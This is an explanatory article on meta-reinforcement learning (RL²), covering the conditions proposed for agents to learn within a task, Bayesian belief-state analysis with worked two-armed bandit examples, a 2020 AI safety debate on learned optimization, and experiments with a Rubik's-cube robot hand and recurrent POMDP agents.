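# When reinforcement learning produces agents that learn within a task: observations, memory and task distributions

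## What does it mean for an RL agent to learn a learning algorithm, and what is said to cause it?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The agent practices in episodes, such as one game of chess or one run through a maze.

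In most current systems the policy is a neural network. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the strengths of its connections, and they stay fixed once training stops. Its activations are the values it computes from its inputs while it runs, so they change from moment to moment even when the weights do not. In a recurrent network, some activations from one step feed into the next, which lets the network retain some information about what happened earlier. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, can instead draw on a record of earlier inputs, called its context, at each step.

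RL training can produce an agent that keeps learning after its weights are fixed. In an unfamiliar maze, such an agent explores until it finds the exit, then heads more or less straight there on the next run. This involves two learning algorithms. The outer algorithm is the RL procedure that changed the weights during training. The inner algorithm is the procedure by which the trained network, with fixed weights, changes its behaviour in response to what has happened in the current task. Researchers call the phenomenon meta-reinforcement learning, in-context reinforcement learning or, after a 2016 paper, RL². They disagree about what causes it and about whether ordinary RL training produces it without anyone intending it.

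The simplest example is the bandit problem. Suppose a slot machine has two levers, and the left one pays out a quarter of the time and the right one three quarters of the time. If every machine in training has those odds, the agent only needs the habit of pulling right, which the outer algorithm can store in the weights. If the odds differ from machine to machine, no fixed habit does well on all of them, so the agent has to try both levers, keep track of what they pay, and settle on the better one.

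Each machine in this example is a task instance. The collection of machines, with the probability of meeting each, is the task distribution. The odds are a hidden task variable because they determine which action is best, but the agent cannot observe them directly. A decision problem in which the current observation leaves out something relevant to the best action is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

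### The RL² set-up

Two groups arrived at nearly the same training method in 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) at UC Berkeley and OpenAI proposed using a slow, general-purpose RL algorithm to train a recurrent network until the network itself behaved like a fast learning algorithm, instead of designing fast algorithms by hand. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind built on work by Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), who had trained recurrent networks on series of related prediction problems and, at each step, gave the network the correct answer to the previous step as an extra input. RL provides no correct answers, so Wang and colleagues gave the network its previous action and the resulting reward instead.

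In Duan and colleagues' version, training runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a task instance from the task distribution, say one maze layout, and clears the network's memory.
2. The network chooses an action. The environment returns a reward, a new observation and a flag, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise.
3. The network receives four things joined into one input: the new observation, the action it has just taken, the reward for that action, and the flag. It updates its memory and chooses again.
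4. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to a starting position in the same maze and keeps its memory.
5. After a set number of episodes in that maze the trial is over. The program draws a new maze and wipes the memory.

The outer algorithm uses many such trials to adjust the weights $\theta$, and it aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \rho}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

where $M$ is a task instance drawn from the distribution $\rho$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number no greater than one that makes later rewards count for less. What matters here is the range of the sum. It runs over every step of the trial, across all its episodes, where standard RL would sum over a single episode. A wasted minute in the first run can therefore pay for itself in the second.

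In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent gets five pulls on a machine with eleven levers. Nine levers always give a reward of 1 and one always gives 5, but the position of the 5 lever changes from machine to machine. The eleventh lever gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount reveals which lever gives 5. Pulling one of the first ten levers at random returns 1.4 on average and pulling the eleventh returns 0.55, so an agent that maximized only its next reward would never pull the eleventh. The trained agent pulled it once, then used its other four pulls on the lever that gave 5. The outer algorithm found this strategy, which no one had programmed, because it optimized reward over the whole sequence of pulls.

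The two papers use "trial" and "episode" differently. Duan and colleagues call the full encounter with one task instance a "trial", which may contain several episodes. Wang and colleagues call it an "episode", and in their bandit experiments a "trial" is one pull of a lever. In both papers, the network keeps its memory for as long as the task instance lasts and loses it when a new one begins. Wang and colleagues leave out the end-of-episode flag and, for bandits, add a step counter.

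None of this requires a special kind of RL. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes RL² as a general POMDP method applied to a distribution of tasks. Duan and colleagues made the same connection in 2016, and traced the idea of treating an unknown environment as partially observable to control theory from 1960.

### What frozen weights show

Switching off the outer algorithm, which changes the network's weights, shows whether the network can adapt through its activations alone. Wang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-lever machines, with 100 pulls per machine and new odds drawn at random for each one. They then set the learning rate to zero, so that no weight could change, and gave the network 300 new machines. It still moved from trying both levers to favouring the better one, so the improvement within a machine had to come from the activations.

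The network lost less reward than two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index method, which is the optimal solution for problems of this kind. These results somewhat overstate the method's typical performance, because the researchers tried 100 random training settings and averaged the best five. They show that RL training can produce such a network, but give little indication of how often it will.

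The maze results of Duan and colleagues are more mixed. They trained the agent on 1,000 small mazes, with two runs in each, and tested it on 1,000 others. Successful runs took 52.4 steps on average at the first attempt and 39.1 at the second, so the agent carried something useful from one run to the next. When it was given more than the two runs it had trained with, the average rose back to about 43. In some mazes the agent found the target, lost track of it, and had to search again. These numbers, too, come from the best training run, and results varied a good deal with the network's random starting weights.

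The inner algorithm need not resemble the outer one. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, tested a network with frozen weights on a bandit whose odds held steady for a while and then began to shift. The network relied more on recent results when the odds were shifting than when they were steady. From its behaviour, they estimated learning rates orders of magnitude larger than the outer algorithm's rate of 0.00005. This comparison is loose, because the network's rate describes how far its choices move after a win or a loss, while the outer algorithm's describes how far weights move in training. The change in the network's rate is better evidence that the two algorithms differ, because the outer algorithm's rate was fixed and could not rise when the odds became unstable.

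If an agent adapts to a task while its weights are frozen, the adaptation must happen in its activations. But this does not show what the activations compute, including whether the network works out each new task or only recognises which of a familiar set it is facing. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) examines the second possibility with agents whose memory the experimenters reset between episodes.

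### Two lists of conditions

In a 2018 paper that offers a theory of how the brain learns from reward, Wang and colleagues wrote that three conditions together "are sufficient to produce a form of 'meta-learning'". The first is that the system is a recurrent network whose inputs include or come with information about the actions taken and the rewards received. The second is that an RL procedure adjusts the network's weights. The third is that learning takes place over a series of interrelated tasks.

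Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of both the 2016 and the 2018 paper and at the time DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, put the claim more strongly in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Matt Botvinick*). He said that if a system has memory, RL shapes the function of that memory, and training covers a series of interrelated tasks, then in a sense "you can't avoid this happening". He found it appealing that nobody had to engineer this, whereas other meta-learning methods were algorithms that someone had designed.

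When the interviewer suggested that a recurrent structure might be needed, Botvinick replied that any memory would do, and cited a network that reads from and writes to separate memory slots. That example supports his claim about memory but doesn't show that it holds for RL. In their 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues class this work, by Santoro and others, as supervised learning, in which the network trains on correct answers.

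Lee Sharkey's list comes from AI safety. In February 2023 he argued, in Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), that four ingredients are required for RL² to emerge. (Conjecture is an AI safety company. "Learned optimization" is the case in which a trained network itself runs an optimisation process, and writers disagree about whether an inner algorithm of this sort qualifies.) The four are:

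- observations that correlate with reward;
- observations that correlate with the agent's history of actions;
- a memory state that persists through time;
- training on a distribution of tasks.

Sharkey explains how each contributes. The agent can come to represent whether it is getting closer to a valuable state because some observations correlate with reward. Other observations reflect its past actions, so it can judge whether those actions brought it closer. That judgement depends on the task instance, since a corridor that leads to the exit in one maze is a dead end in another, so the agent also has to represent the features that distinguish the current instance. Persistent memory lets it use new evidence to refine its estimates of which instance it is in and what to do there. The distribution of tasks makes this learning worthwhile, because an agent that only ever meets one maze can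 memorise a sequence of turns.

This is an argument about mechanism, and Sharkey ran no experiment that removed an ingredient. The DeepMind group removed at least one, the reward input to their bandit agents, and performance fell to chance.

The two versions disagree less than their counts of three and four conditions suggest. Sharkey doesn't count RL training because he takes it for granted, and he splits what the agent observes into two conditions. The important differences are in what each version requires of the agent's inputs.

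| | Wang and colleagues, 2016 | Wang and colleagues, 2018 | Botvinick, Lex Fridman Podcast | Sharkey, Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Recurrent network | Recurrent network | Any memory that RL can shape | Any persistent memory state |
| Training by RL | Listed | Listed | Listed | Assumed |
| Tasks | Interrelated series | Interrelated series | Interrelated series | A distribution |
| Reward in the input | The last reward itself | Information about rewards | Not listed | An observation correlated with reward |
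| Actions in the input | The last action itself | Information about actions | Not listed | An observation correlated with past actions |

Botvinick probably did not mean to leave out the inputs. Earlier in the same conversation, he said the prefrontal cortex holds a memory of what you did and how much reward you got, and a network can only remember information it has received. But his spoken version is the easiest to repeat, and anyone who uses it to check a training run will overlook the inputs, which the experiments depended on.

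Sharkey's wording departs from the experiments in the opposite direction. He mentions the inputs but requires only that they correlate with reward, whereas the 2016 experiments fed the reward in directly as a number. The 2018 paper gives some support to this looser requirement, since in its theory any signal robustly correlated with reward, such as the taste of juice, can serve the same purpose. Sharkey sets bandits aside as a rare exception because a bare slot machine shows the agent nothing about what it did or won. Yet much of the evidence for RL² comes from bandit experiments, which could provide it only because the researchers added the missing observations by hand.

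### Necessary, sufficient, or normal?

Claims about these conditions tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether each condition is necessary for the inner algorithm to appear, which can be tested by removing the conditions one at a time. The bandit result shows that an agent cannot adapt without information about reward, but it does not show that the reward has to arrive as a separate number. Observations can also carry this information, as when an agent in a maze sees that it has reached the exit.

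Another question is whether these conditions are sufficient. Botvinick's "can't avoid" implies that they are, which is much harder to support, because a single training run that meets every condition and yields no adaptation counts against it. The DeepMind group's own results give some reason for caution. In a task from the 2018 paper, where the agent has to work out which of two unfamiliar pictures earns a reward, 14 of 50 trained networks reached the maximum score. The other 36 may have adapted less well rather than not at all, but the results still varied under identical conditions.

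Taken literally, Sharkey's ingredients are also not sufficient. A slot machine could display the last lever pulled and have a lamp that glows brighter when the average payout across its levers is higher. The lamp correlates with reward and the display with past actions. If the agent has a memory and many different machines to train on, all four ingredients are present, but its observations don't show which lever is better. To be sufficient, the observations would have to carry information about which action is best in the particular instance, which is a stronger requirement than correlation.

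Sharkey says ordinary RL training nearly always meets the conditions, even when nobody has set out to produce an inner algorithm, partly because he counts a single maze with a random starting position as a distribution of tasks. That is very different from the thousands of differing machines and mazes used in the 2016 experiments, so evidence that those experiments produced an inner algorithm does not automatically carry over to the single maze.

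## Why would these conditions favour an agent that adapts?

To decide whether a single maze with a random starting position counts as a distribution of tasks, we need to know what the distribution contributes. If the task varies, the agent may need to know something that it cannot see. We can use probability theory to state this idea precisely and, in simple cases, to calculate how much reward an agent can gain by adapting.

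### The task instance as a hidden state

An agent that knows which maze it is in and can see its own position has everything it needs to choose the best turn. Now suppose it isn't told which maze it is in. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a larger problem whose state is a pair $(x_t, m)$, where $x_t$ is the current situation, which the agent observes, and $m$ is the task instance, which it does not. The environment draws $m$ once from the task distribution $\rho$ and keeps it fixed, and the rewards and the next situation can depend on both $x_t$ and $m$. Since the observation leaves out $m$, this is a POMDP.

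In a fully observable problem, an agent can act optimally using only its current observation, but in a POMDP it may also need the past. For example, two agents at the same junction can have good reasons to turn in different directions if one has already found a dead end down the left corridor. The best policy therefore depends on the history $h_t$, which contains all the observations, actions and rewards up to step $t$.

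The agent doesn't have to keep the whole history, however. It can keep a belief state $b_t(m)$, the probability that it is in task instance $m$ given $h_t$. Before it has seen anything, its belief equals $\rho$. After each step, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{P(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t,m)\;b_t(m)}{\sum_{m'}P(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t,m')\;b_t(m')}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the probability that action $a_t$ in situation $x_t$ leads to reward $r_t$ and next situation $x_{t+1}$ if the instance is $m$. The second is the old belief. The denominator sums this product over every possible instance $m'$, so that the new beliefs sum to one. Instances that made the latest result likely gain probability and the others lose it. The agent's reasons for choosing $a_t$ do not appear in the formula because the agent could not see $m$ when it chose, so only the consequences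 of the action are evidence about $m$.

Humplik and colleagues show that $x_t$ and $b_t$ together contain everything in the history that matters for future reward. The Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward over the task distribution, can therefore be a fixed rule that maps the current observation and belief to an action. A network with frozen weights can adapt by following this rule, because its behaviour changes as its belief changes.

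Agents can often act well with less than the full belief. They need more when a task instance also hides something else. For example, in a maze where the agent sees only the nearest walls, it has to work out its position as well as the layout.

### Two arms, two pulls

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.1. A coin flip before each episode determines which arm is which, and the agent gets two pulls per episode. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to an arm being the better one, its expected reward from pulling that arm is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$.

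At the start $p$ is 0.5 for both arms, so the first pull is worth 0.5 whichever arm the agent chooses. If the agent remembers nothing, the second pull is also worth 0.5 and the total is 1.0.

Suppose instead that it pulls the left arm, wins, and remembers this. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{left is good}\mid\text{left paid})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9$$

After a loss, the same calculation gives 0.1, so the right arm is good with probability 0.9. Either way, one arm is now good with probability 0.9, and pulling it has an expected reward of $0.1 + 0.8\times0.9 = 0.82$. The policy that stays after a win and switches after a loss therefore has an expected total reward of $0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32$. No policy can do better, because the expected reward is at most 0.5 for the first pull and at most 0.82 for the second.

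The outer algorithm can reach this policy in small steps. If an agent has won on its first pull and repeats the winning arm with probability $s$, its expected reward on the second pull is $0.18 + 0.64s$. Any increase in $s$ raises that reward, so from the beginning, training pushes the network towards staying after a win. It doesn't push the network towards a general preference for left or right, because both arms give the same average reward across machines.

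### How reward training can imitate Bayes' rule

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why the right probabilities enter training, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network and the network never receives the value of $m$. Suppose the agent pulls left first on 1,000 machines. The left arm is good on about 500 of them and pays on about 450 of those. It is bad on the other 500 or so and pays on about 50 of those. The left arm therefore pays on about 500 machines, and it is the good arm on about 450 of them, or 90%.

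A network that has observed only a payout from the left arm must respond to these 500 machines in the same way. When the outer algorithm adjusts that response, it averages over the machines in the proportions that Bayes' rule would give. Because training in effect groups experience by history, the network only has to learn which action pays best after each history.

Ortega and colleagues also give a formula for a trained policy as a weighted average over the hidden task variable:

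$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;\approx\;\sum_{m}\pi^{*}_{m}(a_t\mid h_t)\;b_t(m)$$

The left side is the probability that the trained network takes action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, which here covers everything before that action. On the right side, $\pi^{*}_{m}(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the probability that an expert who knows the instance is $m$ would take that action, and $b_t(m)$ is the posterior probability that the instance is $m$ given the history. The sum runs over all instances.

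Sharkey cites this formula as what an RL agent's policy approximates, but the paper uses it to describe a network that learns to predict experts' actions. Such a network acts like a Thompson sampler, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. In the two-armed example, the expert always pulls the good arm, so after a win on the left the network pulls left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. The second pull is then worth $0.9\times0.82 + 0.1\times0.18 = 0.756$, and the total is 1.256.

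Training on reward has a different target, which Ortega and colleagues treat separately. Their network estimates how much future reward each action will bring, averaged over the instances that are still possible and weighted by the posterior, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore pulls left every time after a win on the left, which is how it reaches 1.32. Both agents use the same posterior, but only the one trained on reward is Bayes-optimal.

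This also limits what the agent has to remember. In the example, a win on the left and a loss on the right are equally strong evidence for the left arm, and the opposite results are equally strong evidence for the right arm. If $n$ is the number of results that favour the left arm minus the number that favour the right, the odds that the left arm is good are $9^n$ to 1. After ten pulls there are more than a million possible histories of choices and payouts, but only eleven possible values of $n$. A number like this, which keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision, is called a sufficient statistic.

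Ortega and colleagues describe a trained memory as a mechanism for updating sufficient statistics. In their example, a small recurrent network learned to predict tosses of coins with unknown bias, in sequences of ten tosses. Its internal states formed a pattern much like the grid one would draw to count heads and tails. The network was trained on prediction, so the result doesn't show how closely agents trained on reward approach the Bayes-optimal policy. Training also doesn't guarantee the most compact memory, and networks with different random starting weights can end up with different memories.

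### Removing one condition at a time

The two-armed machine shows how much each of Sharkey's ingredients matters. The table gives the highest expected payout over two pulls for an agent that ignores its history and for one that uses whatever history it has.

| Set-up | Ignoring history | Using history |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions present | 1.0 | 1.32 |
| No information about reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
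| Nothing carries over from the first pull | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No record of actions, first pull always left | 1.0 | 1.32 |
| No record of actions, first pull random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Left arm always the good one | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Without information about reward, the agent knows which arm it pulled but not what happened, so its belief stays at one half.

The memory row needs a qualification, because the network in the RL² set-up receives its last action and last reward as inputs, which already give it a memory of one pull. With only two pulls, a network with no other memory could score 1.32. A longer memory first helps on the fourth pull, where the agent can follow the majority of three results instead of only the latest one. This raises the expected payout of that pull from 0.82 to about 0.88.

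A record of actions helps only when the agent couldn't otherwise know what it did. If it always starts with the left arm, it knows without a record that a win came from that arm. If it picks the first arm at random, a win is equally likely whichever arm is good, so it can't learn which one is good from the reward alone. An agent that starts on the left three times in four, with no record of its choice, falls in between and can reach 1.16. Since many RL methods have the agent choose partly at random during training so that it tries different actions, a record may help in training even when the finished policy could do without one.

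In the last row, an agent that always pulls left has an expected reward of 1.8. Adapting doesn't improve on this and can even reduce it. An agent that starts on the left but switches after a loss expects 1.72, because it moves to the bad arm after a rare loss on the good one.

### A test for whether adaptation pays

In the rows where history is worthless, the best second pull is the same whatever the agent has experienced. This suggests a more general test than the list of ingredients. Can the agent learn about a hidden task variable from its history, and would learning about it change the best action?

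For a single final choice, the gain from using history is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\max_a Q(h,a)\big]\;-\;\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[Q(h,a)\big]$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ after history $h$, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over the histories the agent might have. The first term lets the agent choose a different action after each history, while the second makes it commit to one action for all of them. In the two-armed example, the difference is $0.82 - 0.5 = 0.32$. It is zero whenever some single action is best after every history. For earlier choices the calculation also has to count what an action will teach the agent, which is why pulling the poorly paid eleventh lever was worthwhile in Wang and colleagues' 2016 experiment.

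A training run can have all four ingredients and still fail this test. Suppose the left arm is the good one on 95% of machines instead of half. The odds are still hidden, the machines still vary, and the agent still sees and remembers its actions and rewards. But after one loss on the left, that arm is still the good one with probability 0.68, so a fixed habit of pulling left is optimal over two pulls. After two losses on the left, the probability falls to 0.19, so an agent with a third pull should switch. Whether adaptation helps can therefore depend on how lopsided the distribution is and how long the agent spends with each instance.

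The single maze with a random starting position can also meet or fail these conditions, depending on what the agent observes. If the agent observes its coordinates, its starting position isn't hidden, and a fixed rule that assigns a turn to each location is enough. If it sees only nearby walls and several junctions look alike, the best turn depends on a hidden position that its recent path helps to reveal. Even then, the agent could have memorised the maze's layout in training, so it only has to work out where it is, which is easier than exploring an unfamiliar maze.

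Ortega and colleagues argue that variation within a single environment can lead to learning to learn, even if nobody designs a task distribution. A learner with finitely many memory states that predicts one endless stream of data must return to at least one of those states repeatedly, and the process that produces the data may be in a different condition each time. For the learner, each return resembles the start of a new task instance with a hidden variable. They conclude that designers then have little control over what the system learns. The argument is about prediction, though, and for an agent the variation must also change which action is best.

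### Why weight updates do not do this job

It is odd to train a second learning algorithm when one is already running, because the outer algorithm also responds to wins and losses and might seem able to do the adapting itself. AI safety researchers debated this in 2020, after Botvinick's interview drew their attention to the DeepMind results.

Evan Hubinger argued that the outer algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted and received its reward, so if acting well requires learning during the episode, the network has to do that learning itself.

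Another participant replied that an RL algorithm can update the weights after every step, and that he would still expect a recurrent network trained on many bandits to learn how to learn. Hubinger answered that even those updates arrive only after the action. But what a recurrent network remembers about a pull can also affect only later pulls, and a weight update could have taken place by then too. Timing explains why weight updates can't help during an episode when they come at its end, as they do in many systems, but not why a network would still benefit from its own memory when they come after every step.

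The same participant proposed a different explanation. To play a bandit well, an agent must track sufficient statistics. A network with memory can learn to jump between values of these statistics as the task requires. Gradient updates make only small, local changes to the weights, and a small step along the gradient is not guaranteed to produce the right policy for the new evidence.

The two-armed machine shows how large the mismatch can be. An agent without memory has a single weight, which sets its probability of pulling left, starting at 50%. It pulls left and wins. By Bayes' rule, the left arm is now good with probability 0.9, so the agent should pull it again. But with the simplest policy-gradient rule and the learning rate of 0.00005 from Wang and colleagues' 2018 experiment, its probability of pulling left rises to only about 50.0006%. After a loss, the reward is zero, so this rule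 leaves the weight unchanged.

A learning rate of about 4.4 would raise the probability to 90% after one win. But the change would remain in the weights for the next machine, whose left arm is as likely to be bad as good. In a large network, steps of that size would also damage other information stored in the weights. The outer algorithm has to take small steps because it averages over many machines, but with only two pulls per machine, the agent has to make large changes. Memory lets the network make a large change for one machine and discard it before the next.

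Training can be designed so that weight updates adapt a network to a single task. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), for example, trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps are enough to fit a new task. The participant who proposed the explanation from sufficient statistics suggested that MAML would probably arrange the weights so that gradient steps could move easily between those statistics. The obstacle is therefore that ordinary training does not specifically favour this arrangement.

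Another advantage of an inner algorithm is that it can be specialised. It can build in the fact that one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, so a single loss is enough to make it switch. A general RL algorithm also has to work for problems where one loss means very little.

### Should anyone have been surprised?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher in the 2020 debate, objected to treating the DeepMind result as a discovery. He argued that the best policy in the bandit problems has to track past rewards and use them to choose its next action. RL algorithms search for policies that earn high reward, so it is unsurprising when one finds such a policy. He compared it to a network that plays the video game Pong and uses the ball's position to move the paddle. In his view, researchers speak of a "learning algorithm" in the bandit case because their field had long studied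 bandits and already called the methods for solving them learning algorithms.

The mathematics supports Shah's view of the best policy, which in both Pong and the bandit task uses whatever available information bears on the choice. The Pong comparison leaves out the bandit agent's need for memory, since the ball is on the screen but the evidence about a slot machine comes from earlier pulls. Shah accepted that one could reasonably describe the bandit agent either as responding to its observations or as having acquired a separate learning algorithm.

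His second step, from the best policy to the one that training finds, needs more caveats. Training depends on exploration, because an agent can't learn the value of a strategy it never tries. On the eleven-lever machine, pulling the informative lever loses reward unless the agent also uses what it reveals, so training has to find both behaviours together. Training a neural network is also a non-convex problem, so the outer algorithm, which improves the policy in small steps, can get stuck at a policy that no small step improves, even though a much better one exists. Ortega and colleagues assume in their analysis that training finds the best solution, and they call this "a very strong assumption". They add that success also depends on the network's memory capacity and on how many different histories it has to tell apart.

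Some participants found Shah's dismissal hard to reconcile with the evident surprise of the DeepMind researchers, several of whom had published on machine learning before. Some surprise is compatible with the theory, which identifies the best policy but does not guarantee that a particular network will reach it. The 2016 experiments showed that small recurrent networks could come close on several kinds of bandit.

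Shah's argument also limits what anyone can infer from those experiments about learned optimisation. In the two-armed example, an agent earns the highest possible reward by following a simple rule, staying after a win and switching after a loss. It doesn't need to search by considering possible actions and comparing the results, though many readers had taken the experiments as evidence that trained networks come to do this.

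## What must the agent observe about reward and its own actions?

An agent can adapt only if its history contains evidence about the hidden task variable. Wang and colleagues gave their bandit agents each reward as a number, but the condition in Sharkey's Conjecture post is only that observations correlate with reward. A robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 adapted without receiving reward as an input. How much an agent needs to observe depends on what varies between task instances.

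### Hidden rewards and hidden dynamics

The belief update multiplies the old belief in instance $m$ by the probability of the latest reward and situation. That probability splits into two factors:

$$P(r_t,x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t,m)=P(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t,m)\;P(r_t\mid x_t,a_t,x_{t+1},m)$$

The first factor covers the dynamics, or how the situation changes after an action, and the second covers the reward that comes with the change. If a factor has the same value for every instance, it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total, so it doesn't change the beliefs.

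Suppose a robot has to push a box to a marked spot, and the floor is more slippery in some instances of the task than in others. The robot can learn about the floor by watching how far the box slides. Seeing the reward would add no information about the floor, because reaching the spot earns the same reward on every floor. The robot also needs to know that the spot is worth reaching, but the outer algorithm can store that in the weights.

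Now suppose the floor never changes, but the rewarded spot is unmarked and differs from instance to instance. The box slides the same way wherever the spot is, so the dynamics factor cancels. The robot can learn where the spot is only from the reward or an observation that stands in for it.

Bandits are an extreme case of hidden reward. As Duan and colleagues point out, a bandit is stateless. Pulling an arm doesn't change the machine, so there are no dynamics to observe and the payout is the only evidence about which arm is better. That is why bandit agents' performance fell to chance without the reward input. We can infer little from this result about mazes or robots, where an agent can see some of the effects of its actions.

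### Observations that stand in for reward

An agent doesn't need to receive the reward as a number if it can work it out from what it sees. In the maze experiment by Duan and colleagues, the agent gained 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. The target was a red block, so the images already contained most of the information that a reward input would add. A score on a screen can also convey the reward. The outer algorithm still uses the reward to adjust the weights, which is how the network can learn which observations go with success.

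This works only if the agent can tell what the signal means in the current instance. Suppose the two-armed machine from the previous section hides its payout but rings a bell whenever it pays. The bell is then as useful as the payout. But if half the machines, chosen at random, ring for losses instead, the bell no longer helps, even though on any single machine it is still perfectly correlated with the payout, positively or negatively. A normal machine with a good left arm rings on 90% of left pulls and 10% of right pulls, and so does a reversed machine with a good right arm. An agent that hears only the bell can't tell these two machines apart, however long it plays.

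A signal that correlates with the reward within each instance is therefore enough only if that relation stays the same across the task distribution, or if the agent has other evidence of how it has changed.

### A robot hand with no reward input

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a recurrent network in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered hand, then ran it on a real hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network controlled the fingers.

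Physical properties of the simulation, such as friction, gravity, the size and mass of the cube, and the delay between a command and the movement, varied from episode to episode. Training began with a single simulated environment, and an automatic procedure widened the range of each setting as the network improved. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the mass of the cube from 36 to 158 grams.

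The network received noisy measurements of the fingertips and the cube, together with the orientation and face angles that the cube should reach next. It did not receive the reward, its previous action or any of the physical settings. A second network, used only during training, estimated future reward and had access to the exact state of the simulation.

The reward depended on how much closer the cube had moved to its goal, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. The network's inputs showed how far the cube was from its goal, so it could infer its progress without receiving the reward as an input. The hand so meets Sharkey's condition about reward. To identify the physics, though, it only needed to observe how the cube and fingers moved.

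To test for adaptation, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip was the slowest, and the average time per flip eventually fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds. They averaged only over trials that reached 50 flips, so the improvement could not come from difficult trials ending early. But the cube started in a random and often awkward position, which could explain part of the improvement.

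Wiping the network's memory gives better evidence. When the researchers did this after the 10th and 30th flips, without changing the physics, the next flip took significantly longer and later flips got faster again, so the hand had been relying on something in its memory. When they changed the physics but kept the memory, the flips also slowed down, and the hand failed more often than after a memory wipe. The researchers think it was still making movements that suited the old physics. In a third test, they disabled a random joint partway through. The failure rate jumped and then declined, but it never quite fell to the rate in trials where a joint had been broken from the start.

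A memory wipe also erases short-lived information, such as how fast the cube is moving, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the memory held the physical settings. The researchers trained separate small networks to predict those settings from the memory. At the start of a trial, the predictions were close to guesses. Within seconds, the networks correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. For the mass of the Rubik's cube, accuracy reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less for turning its faces. These predictions can't show that the hand used the information, but the tests that changed the physics show that its performance depended on adjusting to the changes.

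Akkaya and colleagues use "meta-learning" to mean learning about the environment's dynamics, which engineers call online system identification. Their results suggest that an agent can adapt to varying physics without a reward input, but they don't show that the robot hand could discover an unknown goal, because it could always observe the goal.

### What happens when researchers change the inputs

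If hidden rewards and hidden dynamics call for different evidence, the most useful inputs should differ between tasks. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, give some evidence that they do. They trained recurrent agents that all received observations but varied in their other inputs and settings, and reported which version did best on each group of tasks.

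| Task | What the agent can't see | Past rewards in the best version | Past actions in the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Circle | Where the goal is | Yes | No |
| Wind | A constant wind | No | Yes |
| Cheetah-Vel | The target speed | Yes | Yes |
| Eight walking and running tasks | Either velocities or positions | No | Yes |
| Two robots with varying physics | Density, friction and power | No | No |

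In Semi-Circle, the agent moves around a plane and earns a reward only when it is close to a hidden goal. It can tell from its position where it has looked and from the reward whether the goal was there, so it has little need for its past actions. In Wind, the goal stays in the same place from episode to episode, but an unknown wind pushes the agent off course. The best version of the agent in this task did not observe past rewards.

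The last row is harder to interpret because a good score has two possible explanations. The agent may have inferred enough about the robot's physics from the sequence of positions and speeds, or it may have found a way of moving that worked across the whole range.

These versions performed best among many combinations, each trained four times. Their results show that an agent can do well without a particular input, but not how much that input would have helped. Ni and colleagues report the effect of a single change for one task, in which a simulated walker could observe its positions and joint angles but not its velocities. Adding past rewards to its inputs raised its average score from 981.6 to 1345.0. They suggest that the rewards helped reveal the speed of the walker's body. If so, the rewards were useful because they measured something hidden in the walker's current state, not because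 the goal was unknown.

That result probably overstates the usual benefit. Ni and colleagues chose the task where the change in inputs made the largest difference, and the original version's scores had a standard deviation of 339 across its four runs. They found that past rewards also helped on other tasks with hidden velocities, but the version without them was the best on average across all eight walking and running tasks.

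An extra input can help even when it contains no new information. *RL3* (2023) gave an RL² agent estimates of the future reward from each action in the current task. The agent could in principle have calculated these from its history, but receiving them increased its long-term reward, greatly shortened training and improved its performance on tasks outside the training distribution. The belief calculation shows what an ideal reasoner could infer from the inputs, but a network has to learn to make that inference, and some forms of the same evidence make it easier to learn.

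### Why the agent needs a record of its actions

In Wind, the agent's next position is its old position plus its action plus the wind. Suppose it has moved 0.05 to the right. If its action was 0.10 to the right, the wind is 0.05 to the left. If its action was 0.02 to the right, the wind is 0.03 to the right. The agent therefore can't infer the wind from its movement unless it also knows its action.

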